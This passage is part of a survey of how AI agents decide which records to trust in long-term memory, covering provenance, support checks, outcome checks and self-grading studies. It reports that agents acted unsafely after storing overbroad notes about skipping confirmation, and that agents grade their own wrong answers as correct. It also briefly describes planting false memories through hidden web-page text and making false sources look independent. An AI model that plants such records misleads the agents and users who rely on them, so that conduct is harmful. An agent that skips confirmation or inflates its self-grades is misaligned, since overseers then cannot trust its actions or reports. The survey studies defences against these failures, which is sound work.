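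The "review everything correlated" rule is much simpler than GovMem. It sends any candidate without independent support to a person and applies the source and scope check to the rest. It made two false promotions, compared with GovMem's one, but it promoted 59 safe candidates rather than 30 and sent 59 candidates to people rather than 83. In a subset of 83 candidates, GovMem sent more than half of those with independent support to review anyway. The simple rule seems better for most purposes, and Qi and colleagues don't claim that GovMem beats it. GPT-5.5 may suit a team with less time for review if the team can accept that about one in ten promotions will be false.

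Results on other projects were much worse. Qi and colleagues extracted 361 candidates from public records of two coding agents, SWE-agent and OpenHands, and had two people review 133 of them. The reviewers rejected 114, left 19 for further review and found none safe to promote automatically. The 133 included 72 that the dependency-aware rule had promoted and 11 that had passed a separate verification check. All 11 were worthless as memories, and what had counted as verification was usually standard test output, a warning, a file listing or the agent's own account of its debugging.

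This shows that independent support can't justify promoting a candidate that contains nothing reusable. It isn't an estimate of how often GovMem fails, because the researchers deliberately chose suspicious and borderline cases.

The two reviewers initially agreed on only 78 of the 133 decisions, or 58.6%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.21. They mostly disagreed about whether to reject a candidate or review it further, and they never both approved the same one. They agreed on how the evidence was related in only 56.4% of cases, so even people who have the records often can't tell whether two observations are independent.

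### True facts with a single source

Requiring independent support can exclude facts that only one source can know. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*, tested this with teams of six agents that shared a memory. Agents received true and false information in fictional scenarios, read one another's stored claims, and sometimes restated them as new candidate claims. A separate agent then answered questions using only the shared memory. The researchers repeated the tests with four models, including Claude Opus 5.

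Three rules discounted copies: a vote that merged near-duplicates, the 2009 method for detecting copying, and GovMem's simple rule of reviewing everything correlated. Depending on the model, these rules admitted 12% to 31% of false claims and 5% to 13% of true ones. For every model, a false claim was about twice as likely as a true one to be admitted, so the likelihood ratio was below 1. GovMem's rule, however, had reached a ratio of 23 on Qi and colleagues' candidates.

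The two tests differ in several ways. The team test counts a claim that would go to a person for review as not admitted, which lowers the figure for true claims. In some scenarios, only one agent starts with the true fact, so no other agent can corroborate it. A rule that counts independent sources also depends on accurate lineage, but the rules couldn't see the true lineage of each claim, so they could mistake a reworded copy for a second source.

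The best rule in the team test promoted a recent claim from an authoritative source if nothing contradicted it, regardless of how many sources supported it. This rule would admit the owner's remark about Fridays and hold back the cache note. It admitted 12% to 16% of false claims and 13% to 48% of true ones. The rate for true claims was about three times the rate for false ones with three models, but the two rates were about equal with Llama 3.1. Under this rule, the answering agent repeated false claims 6% to 9% of the time, compared with 22% to 47% under the other rules that let it answer regularly. The agent answered about 90% of questions correctly in the two scenario types that supplied an authoritative source, but none in scenarios that combined a background fact with a later update.

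When the shared memory contained a false claim and nothing that contradicted it, the answering agent repeated the claim 97% to 99% of the time.

### The limits of provenance

Knowing a record's origin doesn't show that it is accurate. Joshi notes that provenance establishes "source support, not external truth". If the owner had the wrong day in mind, Eywa would preserve the mistake. A source that others often copy isn't necessarily accurate either. When Dong and colleagues used only the ten bookstores that others seemed to copy most, they got the right authors for 58% of books, fewer than they got by simple voting among all the stores.

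Lineage is also often incomplete. In the team test, the program logged which claims an agent had retrieved, but it relied on the agent to declare which of them it was restating, and agents sometimes didn't. To be safe, a program could count everything in the prompt as a parent, but then almost nothing would look independent. If an agent had read the cache note and then made a new observation from the next build log, that observation would be wrongly treated as derived from the note.

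*Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) found that recovering missing provenance helped models keep many more valid memories when checking them, but how consistently they rejected unsupported ones still varied by model. Even complete provenance doesn't settle how much two records add to each other. *Beyond Memory Majority* (2026) observes that memories from one source can complement each other for one question and repeat each other for another. For example, two notes from the same build log could separately establish how long the build took and why it failed, but if both explained the failure, neither could confirm the other's explanation.

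Someone who plants a false record can also make it look well sourced. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes one way to plant records, using hidden text on a web page. False sources can also be made to look independent. In Dong and colleagues' simulations, 1,000 sources that copied everything from one another couldn't overturn a single true value held by 25 honest sources, but six that copied only half of their answers could. A program can limit this by filling in the provenance fields from its own logs and ignoring any claims about origin in the record's text, as OpenClaw's filter does when it removes untrusted material before scoring. This prevents text from a web page from being mistaken for the owner's, but it doesn't stop a false statement that arrives through the owner's own account.

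## Does the linked evidence support what the record says?

The memory program could attach Monday's build log to the cache note, and the link would be genuine, but the log doesn't support the word "unless". To find gaps like this before promotion, a *support check* fetches the passages that a record cites and has a language model or a person judge whether they support the record's whole meaning.

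That meaning includes more than names and numbers. A record can get those right and still add a cause, move an event in time, or drop a speaker's doubt. In *Memory Is a Derivation*, Liu and Zhao divide a record *m* into "obligations", the separate claims and relations that all have to hold. The evidence *E* supports the record only if it supports every obligation in the set *O*(*m*):

$$\mathrm{supported}(m, E) = 1 \iff E \text{ supports every } o \in O(m)$$

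The record "The user moved to Boston because of the new job" needs evidence of the move, the job, and the job causing the move. The cache note needs evidence that leaving the cache in place causes builds to fail.

### Asking one model several times

Zhang and Li (2026), in *ConsistencyGate*, turned the support check into a simple promotion rule:

1. A language model extracts a candidate fact *m* from a source text *c*.
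2. The program asks a model how strongly the text supports the fact, from 0 (contradicted) through 0.5 (ambiguous) to 1 (fully supported).
3. It repeats the question *K* times and averages the scores.
4. It stores the fact if the average reaches a threshold τ.

$$\hat{p}(m \mid c) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s_k, \qquad \text{admit if } \hat{p} \geq \tau$$

Zhang and Li recommend five questions and a threshold of 0.7. They tested the rule on equal numbers of correct and false facts, so storing everything would give a false-promotion rate (which they call "contamination") of 50%. In two of the tests, they used existing collections of long conversations, LoCoMo and MSC, and made each false fact by changing one detail in a correct one, such as changing Sweden to Germany in "Caroline moved from Sweden 4 years ago". The third test used short synthetic texts.

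The odds that an admitted fact is correct equal the check's likelihood ratio, because half the candidates were correct. On LoCoMo, this ratio is 65.9/34.1, or about 1.9. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-32B. Its third and last columns were calculated from the published rates.

| Test | Correct facts admitted | False facts admitted | False-promotion rate | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
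| LoCoMo conversations | 58% | 30% | 34.1% | 1.9 |
| MSC conversations | 93% | 54% | 36.7% | 1.7 |
| Short synthetic texts | 100% | 1.2% | 1.2% | About 80 |

The gap matters when choosing a rule from published results. If 80% of an agent's candidates are true, a ratio of 80 would leave about one false record in every 300 promoted, while the ratios from the conversations would leave one in eight or nine. The synthetic test was easy because it used only five source texts, all unambiguous, and some of the false facts included a clause that openly contradicted the source. The same family of models wrote the false facts and checked them. Zhang and Li treat the synthetic result as an upper bound. An agent's history looks more like the conversations than the synthetic texts.

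The choice of model made a large difference. Gemma 4 31B and Llama 3.3 70B both reached a ratio of about 4.3 on LoCoMo, but only 2.7 and 2.1 on MSC. All four models that Zhang and Li tested rejected 32% to 48% of the correct LoCoMo facts. The prompt requires explicit support, and the evidence for a LoCoMo fact is often scattered across many turns of conversation. The conversation tests are also small, with 50 and 41 pairs of facts.

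They may even overstate how well the rule works. Before testing, Zhang and Li put the correct version of every fact into memory, and the program searched that memory for context when it judged each candidate. It could therefore often compare a false fact with the right answer. A working agent's memory may lack the right answer or contain the same wrong one several times. If five records already name the cache as the cause, a check that searches memory for support would find it in those records.

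### Why repeating the question adds little

On the synthetic texts, asking ten questions instead of one lowered Qwen's false-promotion rate from 6.9% to 5.6% but raised the time per fact from 75 to 683 milliseconds. Llama 3.3's rate stayed at 0.2% regardless of the number of questions. These runs used a threshold that rises as the memory fills up. Using a stricter threshold had a larger effect. With five questions, raising it from 0.3 to 0.7 cut Qwen's rate from 6.9% to 1.2%.

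A simple model explains the pattern. Suppose each score is the sum of the score *s* that a perfect checker would give, the model's own misreading *b* of this particular record, and a random variation $e_k$. The average is then

$$\hat{p} = s + b + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} e_k$$

Asking more questions shrinks the last term but doesn't change *b*. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls the extreme case a "self-consistent error", in which a model answers a question incorrectly and 15 more samples all have the same meaning as the first answer. A model that accepts "unless" as a fair summary of Monday's log will probably accept it every time if asked five times.

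Changing the model helps more than rewording the question. *SynthAVE* (2026), on labelling data for online shops, combined 21 judges built from different models and prompts. Their errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so the 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. The panel still beat every individual judge. But in two of Kohli's three language tests, the best single model beat a panel of nine, by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Giving more weight to accurate judges recovered at most 11% of the accuracy that the panel lost to shared errors. Kohli's main tests closely resemble a support check, so a team that can afford five calls to a weak model would probably do better to buy one call to a stronger model.

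### Evidence beyond the citations

A record can fail the check because its citations are poor. Liu and Zhao tested how often this happens with a procedure called DerivAudit. They took 400 records that memory programs had written from LoCoMo and from HaluMem, the benchmark of fictional users, and judged each record twice. The first judgment used only the passages that the record cited. The second added up to 12 passages that a keyword search found in the conversation from before the program wrote the record. Older memories didn't count as independent evidence.

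| | LoCoMo | HaluMem |
|---|---|---|
| Records with insufficient citations | 42.5% | 51.0% |
| Share of those rescued by the wider history | 60.0% | 59.8% |
| All records supported by their citations | 53.5% | 47.0% |
| All records supported by the wider history | 79.5% | 77.0% |

About a fifth of the records stayed unsupported. The other records that failed at first did have supporting evidence, but the program had cited the wrong passages or too few. A rule that rejects every record with insufficient citations would therefore discard more supported records than unsupported ones.

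A wider search can also catch errors that a check of the cited passages misses. In one conversation, Tim mentioned that he was learning the violin and, separately, that he had been playing the piano again for about four months. The program wrote that Tim "has been learning to play the violin for about four months". The cited passages passed the check, but the longer history showed that the four months referred to the piano.

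Other errors changed the status of an event. Sharon Brown hoped to establish a sports academy, but her record described her as building one. Calvin had arranged to continue working with the musician Frank Ocean, but his record described the collaboration as new. These are ordinary mistakes by the programs, not planted ones, and every name in them is correct.

Two instances of a language model labelled the records independently, and a third settled their disagreements. Human reviewers agreed with 96% of the labels in a sample. The search could still have missed relevant passages, so some of the fifth of records labelled unsupported may have had support.

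### How well models perform the check

Liu and Zhao then used three open models to decide which records to admit. They ran each model on three versions of the check, which used the cited passages only, the wider history, or the wider history with a list of the record's obligations. Of the 391 records with a settled label, the wider history supported 313 and did not support the other 78.

*Memory Is a Derivation* reports the two admission rates in the table below. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio. For Qwen with the wider history it is

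$$\mathrm{LR} = \frac{0.901}{0.808} \approx 1.12$$

The last column counts every unsupported record as a false promotion.

| Model | Version of the check | Supported records admitted | Unsupported records admitted | Likelihood ratio | False-promotion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Citations only | 90.4% | 84.6% | 1.07 | 18.9% |
| | Wider history | 90.1% | 80.8% | 1.12 | 18.3% |
| | With obligations | 90.7% | 76.9% | 1.18 | 17.4% |
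| Gemma 4 31B | Citations only | 83.7% | 66.7% | 1.25 | 16.6% |
| | Wider history | 97.1% | 76.9% | 1.26 | 16.5% |
| | With obligations | 93.9% | 59.0% | 1.59 | 13.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Citations only | 94.6% | 83.3% | 1.14 | 18.0% |
| | Wider history | 97.4% | 89.7% | 1.09 | 18.7% |
| | With obligations | 97.4% | 88.5% | 1.10 | 18.4% |

Admitting every record unchecked would give a false-promotion rate of 19.9%. Eight of the nine checks lowered that rate by less than four percentage points. Qwen's ratio of 1.12 is about the same as the ratio for three recalls in the earlier made-up example, even though Qwen's check reads the evidence and a recall counter doesn't.

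The wider history helped the models keep good records. Gemma accepted 58% of the rescued records when it was given only their citations and 95.5% when it was also given the rest of the history. But the extra passages also made Gemma and Llama more likely to accept unsupported records. Listing the obligations helped Gemma most. Qwen's improvement from 84.6% to 76.9% is a difference of six records, which could be chance.

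The same kind of check did better in Zhang and Li's conversation tests because their false facts changed one concrete detail, often with the correct version available for comparison. Memory programs make subtler errors, such as recording a plan as an achievement, and a promotion rule has to catch those. The results also depend on the models and thresholds. These three models are well behind the strongest ones of late 2026, which might do much better.

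### True facts with a false link

Splitting a record into small facts and checking each one can work worse than judging the whole record, because the error may lie in the connection between the facts. On 512 constructed records, Qwen caught 61% of unsupported connections when it judged each record as a whole and 17% when it checked the facts separately. Gemma's rate fell from 94% to zero and Llama's from 60% to zero.

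Splitting a record into separate facts can lose the connection between them. "The build failed", "the agent deleted the cache" and "the next build succeeded" are all true, but the list leaves out the word "unless", so no later step can test the connection it expressed. Checking a record against one passage at a time causes the opposite problem, rejecting a valid record that needs two passages together, as about a fifth of the records with sufficient citations did.

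The errors were especially hard to catch when the related facts lay in different parts of the history. Liu and Zhao wrote 70 sets of matched examples to test this. When the facts were spread out, Qwen caught only 9% of the invalid records when it judged each record as a whole and 11% when it used obligations. A valid record often needs evidence from several conversations, but several plausible facts also make an invalid record more convincing. Liu and Zhao call this the "distributed-evidence paradox".

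In a follow-up, Qwen accepted 88% of the invalid records when the plausible facts were present. When the researchers replaced those facts with irrelevant passages of the same length, it accepted 10% when it judged records whole and none when it used obligations, so longer text wasn't the main cause of the errors. Qwen also detected when they removed evidence that a valid record needed. It evidently read the passages but treated related facts as proof of the relation between them.

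### When more checking does harm

Adding more items to check can cause a model to reject records it had accepted. Liu and Zhao left supported records unchanged but asked the models to confirm extra statements at the same time. Every extra statement was true and supported by the same conversation.

| Model | Admitted with no extra statements | With two | With four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 99.4% | 98.7% | 98.1% |
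| Gemma 4 31B | 93.3% | 12.1% | 2.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97.4% | Not tested | 35.5% |

Qwen's confidence also fell for nearly every record, but its threshold was low enough to still admit them. Gemma had benefited most from a list of obligations on the 391 records, so the same model can gain from a short, relevant list and fail on a longer one. A developer would need to test the list's length with the model that will do the checking.

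Wrongly rejecting a record can do as much harm as wrongly admitting one. In another test, Liu and Zhao gave a model questions that depended on one memory. Replacing the correct memory with a distorted one raised the failure rate by 84 to 93 percentage points, and removing it raised the rate by 93 to 99 points. The questions guaranteed a large effect, but the results show that a check can't protect the agent simply by rejecting more records.

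A record that has passed the check needs checking again if a program later rewrites it. Liu and Zhao followed records through repeated rounds of merging and rewriting. When Gemma first extracted the records, 8% had a changed time and 16% had a changed status, such as a plan described as a fact. By the fourth round, the figures were 70% and 78%. With Qwen, they reached 91% and 93%. The records and settings also varied between rounds, so the rewriting may not explain the whole increase. A program can limit these errors by checking each rewrite against the original passages instead of the previous version.

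### Checking changes to memory

*TRUSTMEM* tries to prevent bad rewrites by training the model that rewrites the memory. A second model scores each proposed change on whether it keeps the important new information, whether it preserves valid old entries, and whether the new text has support. During training, the system generates eight versions of each update and learns to prefer the highest-scoring one to the lowest. Removing the second model's score from the training reward lowered the average result on a set of memory tasks from 66.3 to 58.7.

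The errors this check targets are easy to miss. One older system placed Voltaire in the 17th century, but its source described him as dominating Parisian literature in the 18th. Another entry described a church's mosaics as covering the walls and dome, though according to the source none had survived.

GPT-4o mini judged that 8.08% of the trained system's updates left out something important, 0.14% corrupted a fact and 0.01% added an unsupported one. On HaluMem, only 68% of the same system's stored entries were accurate. The two tests use different texts and scoring rules, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a low rate of unsupported additions doesn't show that almost everything in the store is true.

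TRUSTMEM accepts support from either the new text or the existing memory. This makes sense for an update that combines old and new facts, but it also allows a false entry to justify the next one. If the store already contains the false entry "builds fail unless the cache is cleared", then "clear the cache before the release build" would count as supported.

Anand, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOIR*, check a narrower operation, in which a program merges several similar records into one. The program replaces the originals only if the merged text passes three tests:

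1. At least two of three prompts to a language model find that the merge has lost nothing. One prompt asks for a strict comparison, one works through a checklist, and one tells the model to hunt for a lost fact.
2. The merged text keeps at least 45% of the originals' words, leaving out common words such as "the".
3. It is no longer than 90% of the originals' combined length.

Anand and colleagues had a different model audit 100 merges that passed the tests, and it found no lost facts. Without the tests, 18 of 100 merges lost something. The true loss rate for merges that pass could still plausibly be as high as 3%, because if each merge had a 2.95% chance of losing a fact, there would be a 5% chance of seeing no losses in 100 merges ($0.9705^{100} \approx 0.05$). The rate could be higher if the auditor missed losses. All three prompts go to the same small model, so together they probably provide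 little more evidence than one would.

The safety came at the price of saving almost no space. The active store shrank by 1.42%, while a much more aggressive policy shrank it by 7.15% and lost facts in 63% of its operations. Anand and colleagues put the small saving down to a lack of repetition in the conversations, but the second test may contribute. Its formula counts repeated words separately:

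$$\kappa = \frac{\sum_x \min(f_C(x), f_z(x))}{\sum_x f_C(x)}$$

Here $f_C(x)$ is the number of times the word *x* appears in the originals, and $f_z(x)$ is the number of times it appears in the merged text. Merging two identical cache notes into one gives a score of 0.5, which passes. Merging five gives 0.2, so the test as published would block the merge even though nothing has been lost.

The prompts have the model check whether the merged text preserves the originals, whether or not the originals are true. Two copies of the cache note could merge and pass every test with the wrong word, "unless", intact. A merge that corrected it to "after" would change a detail, which the model is instructed to reject. These tests suit records that already qualify for promotion, but passing them is not a reason to promote a record.

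### Copilot's citations to code

GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, checks its memories just before using them, as GitHub explained in January 2026. When one of Copilot's agents learns something useful about a repository (a project's stored code), it saves the fact with a reason and citations to specific lines. Later sessions load the most recent memories. GitHub prompts the agent to open the cited lines before relying on a memory, and to store a corrected version if the code contradicts it.

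In GitHub's example, a developer updated a version number in three files in one pull request, a proposed set of changes to the code, so the agent recorded that the number must match in all three and cited each line. Another agent that changes the number in one file can then see that it has to change the others.

To test the design, GitHub planted false memories that contradicted the code and cited irrelevant or nonexistent lines. In every case the agents noticed the contradiction and corrected the memory. GitHub doesn't give the number of cases, and errors like these are the easiest to catch by opening a file. The test didn't cover a false generalisation with a genuine citation, like the one in the cache note.

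GitHub also compared agents with and without memory in everyday use. Developers merged 90% of the coding agent's pull requests when it had memory and 83% when it didn't. Positive feedback on the code reviewer's comments was 77% with memory and 75% without. Both differences are highly statistically significant. They show that the whole feature helps, but not how much the citation check contributes, because no group used memory without the check.

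Several features of code make it unusually easy to recheck:

- The source still exists. An agent can open line 12 of a file today, but it can't watch Monday's network fault again.
- A citation can point to an exact line, so checking takes a few quick reads. GitHub measured no significant delay.
- The file is both the source and the thing the record describes. If line 12 contains version 2.1.4, the claim that it does is true.
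- Each branch has its own current version of the code, so the agent can check the version it is about to change. A fact learned from an abandoned branch will fail if the current code doesn't support it.

Even so, in GitHub's own example, the three cited lines show only that the numbers match, while the memory states that they *must* match. If someone later updates only one file, the agent will find that the code no longer fits the memory. The developer may have made a mistake, in which case the memory is useful, or the team may have dropped the rule, in which case the memory is out of date. GitHub's *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* (2026) promises that "stale or inaccurate context is never used", but checking the cited lines can't guarantee this, because they look the same in both cases.

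As a second safeguard, GitHub announced in January that memories would expire automatically after 28 days. According to GitHub's later documentation, the limit applies to unused memories, and the timer may restart when Copilot successfully validates and uses one. As in the older systems, recall can protect a memory from deletion, but here the memory has to pass a check first. Each check is a real test of a well-cited fact about the code, but an overbroad rule with a genuine citation could keep passing and be renewed indefinitely.

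Some of Copilot's memories are not backed by code. In May, GitHub added personal preferences, such as a favoured style for describing changes (*Copilot Memory supports user preferences for Pro, Pro+ users*, 2026). These can include preferences that the user only implied. Their citations may quote the user, but Copilot uses its "best judgment" to decide whether a preference still applies. The overbroad notes about skipping confirmation, which led agents to act unsafely in later tasks, were preferences of this kind.

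The documentation for VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, recommends a stricter process for facts that a whole team depends on. Someone should verify a stable memory against the code, move it into the project's written instructions, and submit the change for the team's normal review. This lets a person check whether "must match" is really the team's rule.

### A faithful record of a wrong source

Like provenance, a support check can't show that the source itself was right.

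| | The source is right | The source is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The record matches it | The owner says the branch is frozen on Fridays, and the agent stores that | The contractor says the owner has lifted the freeze, and the agent stores that as a fact |
| The record goes beyond it | The log shows two builds, and the agent stores "builds fail unless the cache is cleared" | The contractor says the freeze is off this week, and the agent stores that it no longer exists |

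A perfect support check would remove every record that its source doesn't support, but it would keep records that faithfully repeat a false source. If the sources behind an agent's faithful records are right 95% of the time, 5% of the records that pass will still be false. This error rate is close to zero for facts about the current code. For something a person said, it depends on what they know and why they said it.

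A record can also be true without support from its source. One of the good examples in *TRUSTMEM* is an entry that places an Australian air base near Edinburgh, South Australia, although the quoted input gives only the base's name and its distance from Adelaide. The model probably inferred the location, correctly, from the name. A strict support check would reject the entry. That is usually safer, because inferring locations from names would put many other bases in the wrong town.

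Zhang and Li warn that users may mistake memory that has passed such a check for verified fact, which would be especially dangerous in medicine, law and finance. Their program can also approve a plausible but false claim when judging it takes knowledge that the source doesn't contain. A stored copy of the contractor's remark would get the top score for support simply because the transcript contains it word for word. The agent would learn that the remark was false only by asking the owner or finding the branch still locked.

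## Can the results of acting on a record confirm it?

The contractor's false claim about the freeze could pass a support check, but an outcome check would expose it if the agent tried to change the release branch and found it locked. The lock doesn't depend on the contractor, the transcript or the agent, so it can contradict a claim that all three repeat.

### Signals and how they mislead

Agents already receive many signals of this kind, and each can mislead in its own way.

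| Signal | What it shows | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Software test | The code gives the expected result in the cases the test covers | The test may be out of date, or may not cover what the record claims |
| Execution result | The program ran without an error | A database query can run perfectly and return the wrong rows |
| Confirmation on a web page | The site saved a change | The agent may have changed the wrong entry |
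| User correction | The user noticed something wrong | Users miss errors, so silence is weak approval, and some users praise unsafe shortcuts |
| Later measurement | How close a prediction came | The result may arrive late, or be noisy or incomplete |

These signals describe how a task or an action turned out, but a record often makes a narrower claim about the cause.

### How agents copy past work

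*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested how much it matters which results an agent stores. The study ran three agents on GPT-4o mini. One wrote code to answer questions about hospital records, one planned paths for self-driving cars, and one identified attacks in network traffic. For each new task, the agent retrieved similar past tasks with their solutions and used them as examples. These examples are episodic records, not promoted rules, but a wrong one misleads the agent in much the same way.

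Xiong and colleagues found that the more closely a new task resembled a retrieved one, the more the agent's new answer resembled the old answer, which they call "experience-following". This helps when the old answer was right, but when it was wrong, the agent tends to copy the mistake and save it again, giving later tasks another bad example. To trace these errors, the researchers compared the driving agent with a version whose retrieved examples contained correct paths instead of the agent's own. When the agent stored every result, the gap between the two versions widened over the run.

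The researchers then compared four storage rules that began with the same examples. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent got right.

| Storage rule | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the starting examples and add nothing | 17 | 41 | 60 |
| Add every result | 13 | 32 | 60 |
| Add results that a language model approves | 31 | 37 | 61 |
| Add results that match the correct answer | 39 | 51 | 63 |

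Storing everything was never better than storing nothing new. Checking results against the correct answers worked best for all three agents, but this rule stands in for a careful human reviewer, and few working agents have correct answers to compare with.

The language model had mixed results as a replacement. The driving agent did worse when the solutions the model approved were added than when nothing was added. On hospital records, adding approved solutions helped a great deal, even though the published accuracy and store sizes imply that more than half of them were wrong.

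Xiong and colleagues also used later outcomes to remove records. After an agent had retrieved a record a minimum number of times, the program deleted it if the tasks that used it had gone badly on average. A history of outcomes helps only if the judgments of those outcomes are reliable. When outcomes were checked against correct answers, deletion raised accuracy by 1 to 4 percentage points. When the language model judged them, accuracy rose by less than 1 point for hospital records but fell by 3 points for driving and 8 for network attacks.

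### Keeping the verdict with the record

*MemGuard* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) keeps the verdict with the record and uses it again later, whereas most filters make one decision when a record arrives and then discard the reasons for it. When an agent finishes a task, a language model called the verifier reads the log, the final output and any results the agent could see, such as test output or error codes. It scores the attempt from 1 to 5 on four criteria: whether the agent completed the task, whether the evidence supports the output, whether the actions were valid, and whether the lesson would apply elsewhere.

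The program converts each score *v* to a number between 0 and 1 and averages the four to get a reward:

$$R = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{j=1}^{4} \frac{v_j - 1}{4}$$

(The full formula uses the probability the verifier assigns to each possible score, and averages over repeated readings if there are any.) The program attaches four things to each record: the reward, a confidence value, a label of success, failure or uncertain, and the time of the check. These affect the record at several stages:

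- **Admission.** A record becomes active only with a reward of at least 0.70 and a confidence of at least 0.60. Otherwise the program rejects it, holds it as provisional or stores it as a warning. If the reward is close to borderline and the scores also disagree enough, the verifier rereads the log, looking once for supporting evidence and once for risks.
- **Retrieval.** The search ranks active records by relevance, quality, recency and successful reuse, among other things, and subtracts points for conflicts, staleness and verifier doubts.
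- **Retirement.** When records conflict, the program compares their labels first, then their rewards and confidence. It archives weak or outdated records, and keeps at most 384 or 512 active ones, depending on the type of task.

In one example, a web agent filtered a table of users, edited the first row and saw a message that the site had saved the change. It hadn't checked whether the first row was the right one. The verifier gave scores of 3, 3, 3 and 2, for a reward of about 0.44, so "edit the first row" didn't become an active rule. Instead, the program stored a warning to check the row's identity.

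Wang and colleagues compared MemGuard with ReasoningBank, which draws general strategies from successful and failed attempts, and with a filter that used the same verifier only at admission. The table shows success rates in percent for Qwen-3.5-Plus, one of the four models they tested. The last column counts successful steps, not whole tasks.

| Memory | Command line | Software repairs | Web tasks | Web steps |
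|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8 | 76.6 | 44.2 | 42.3 |
| ReasoningBank | 64.6 | 80.1 | 50.5 | 46.2 |
| Verifier at admission only | 64.8 | 81.9 | 52.0 | 50.0 |
| MemGuard | 67.4 | 83.6 | 58.4 | 51.8 |

MemGuard had the highest success rate in all 16 combinations of model and benchmark. It beat the admission-only filter by 1.1 to 6.4 points, so reusing the verdict helps beyond the initial decision to admit a record. The benefit may also grow with time. On 2,294 software issues run in date order, MemGuard and ReasoningBank tied over the first fifth, but MemGuard led by 5.9 points over the last fifth.

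The verifier still wrongly passed 9.3% of the attempts that failed according to benchmark results it was not given. In a separate audit of 800 decisions, Wang and colleagues found 60 wrong approvals and tracked the resulting records. MemGuard kept 38 of these records out of active memory. The agent later retrieved 18 of the other 22, acted on 12, and failed a task after using 6 of them.

A more basic limit is that the verifier scores the attempt, which can succeed even if its lesson is false. On Monday, the agent did get the build to pass. Suppose the verifier gave 5 each for completion, evidence and valid actions, but 1 for whether the lesson would apply elsewhere. The reward would be 0.75, which is above the admission threshold, and with the default settings those scores wouldn't trigger the extra readings. The cache note would then become active if the confidence value was high enough.

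### When the outcome is the fact to store

Some records avoid this problem because they contain the measured result itself, without an explanation. In *Verified experience improves materials prediction with large language models* (Zhang and Tsuda, 2026), a model predicts a property of a material, such as the energy needed to form a crystal. The program then reveals the true value and stores the case for later predictions.

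Zhang and Tsuda tested this on 22 tasks with 942 cases. Their system, MatRecall, improved the median task's performance by 62% over the same model without memory, and by 14.5% over one that could search a fixed library of examples. In a separate test, they compared full records, which included the model's actions and a short lesson, with records of only the case and its verified outcome. The median difference was 0.4%, so most of the useful information came from the verified outcome and almost none from the model's actions and lesson.

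The relevance of the stored cases still mattered. MatRecall's advantage over an agent that could search only the fixed library was about 20% when memory held at least one earlier case from the same group of materials or processes, and about 4% when it held none. For two properties, adding cases from an unrelated task made predictions worse, even though every stored outcome was correct.

These are favourable conditions for an outcome check. Each answer was complete and arrived immediately, whereas laboratory results can be late, noisy or partial. The tasks were also single predictions, and Zhang and Tsuda note that an agent's steps may matter more in long plans. For the build, the equivalent record would give Monday's two results and leave out the agent's explanation.

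### Why self-assessment is no substitute

When no outside result is available, many agents grade their own work. Asadolahi and colleagues studied what happens when such grades decide which memories to trust. For a memory *i*, let $r_i$ be the agent's grade and $U_i$ the true value, where 1 means correct and 0 means wrong. The *self-grade bias* is the difference:

$$b_i = r_i - U_i$$

The *reuse count* $n_i$ is how often the memory goes on to influence the agent. The paper calls the combined problem the "Echo Gap", which exists when two conditions hold for wrong memories:

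$$\mathbb{E}[b_i \mid U_i = 0] > 0, \qquad \mathrm{Cov}(b_i, n_i \mid U_i = 0) > 0$$

The agent grades its wrong memories too highly on average, and it reuses the most overrated ones most often. The second condition follows almost automatically if the search ranks memories by grade, and it makes the grading error grow as the agent reuses those memories.

On factual questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 31% of its own wrong answers as correct, compared with 41% for GPT-5.4 and 54% for the smaller GPT-5.4 mini. Differences in how the researchers determined the correct answers make the models hard to compare.

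The natural remedy is a stronger judge. Asadolahi and colleagues regraded Haiku's memories in several ways and used each result to lower suspicious grades. Before any correction, the stored grades correlated with the truth at 0.22.

| Source of the new grade | Its correlation with the truth | Correlation of its errors with Haiku's bias | Stored grades' correlation with the truth afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
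| Haiku, asked repeatedly | 0.10 | -0.03 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Average of three GPT-5.4 models | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Checker that looks up evidence | 0.76 | 0.05 | 0.81 |

A useful check must be accurate and make different errors from the agent's. Only the checker with outside evidence did well on both counts. The questions were unusually hard for Haiku, and only 15 of the 144 answers it had approved were right, so these figures understate how accurate self-grades would be on easier work.

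### What wrong grades do to later work

Asadolahi and colleagues also tested a complete agent on BIRD, a benchmark of 1,534 questions that the agent answers by writing database queries. For each question, the agent retrieved the four most similar earlier episodes and saw the grades it had given them. It had marked 90% of its correct queries as correct, but also 76% of its wrong ones. A passing self-grade therefore has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2. About 46% of all stored queries were wrong, compared with 42% of those the agent had approved.

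The agent made mistakes on 32% of questions when none of the retrieved episodes was wrong but approved, and on 61% when all four were. The pattern held for easy, medium and hard questions, so difficult questions alone don't explain it. The paper models the loop with two equations:

$$e(p) = e_0 + \kappa p, \qquad p_{\text{next}} = \frac{\ell\, e(p)}{\ell\, e(p) + s\,(1 - e(p))}$$

Here *p* is the share of approved memories that are wrong, and *e* is the agent's error rate. The measured values are $e_0$ = 0.32 for the error rate with clean memories, κ = 0.38 for the effect of bad memories on the error rate, ℓ = 0.76 for the share of wrong queries approved, and *s* = 0.90 for the share of correct queries approved. If memories had no effect on later work, *p* would be 28%. With that effect included, *p* settles at 45%, close to the 42% observed. This feedback loop makes the memory considerably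 worse but doesn't corrupt it completely.

To reduce the damage, the researchers added a program that has no access to the right answer. It flags a query that fails, times out or gives different results on identical runs. It also flags a query that returns nothing when the question should have an answer, or one that searches for a name or value that isn't in the question, which the agent may have copied from another memory. It then changes the flagged episode's grade to "wrong".

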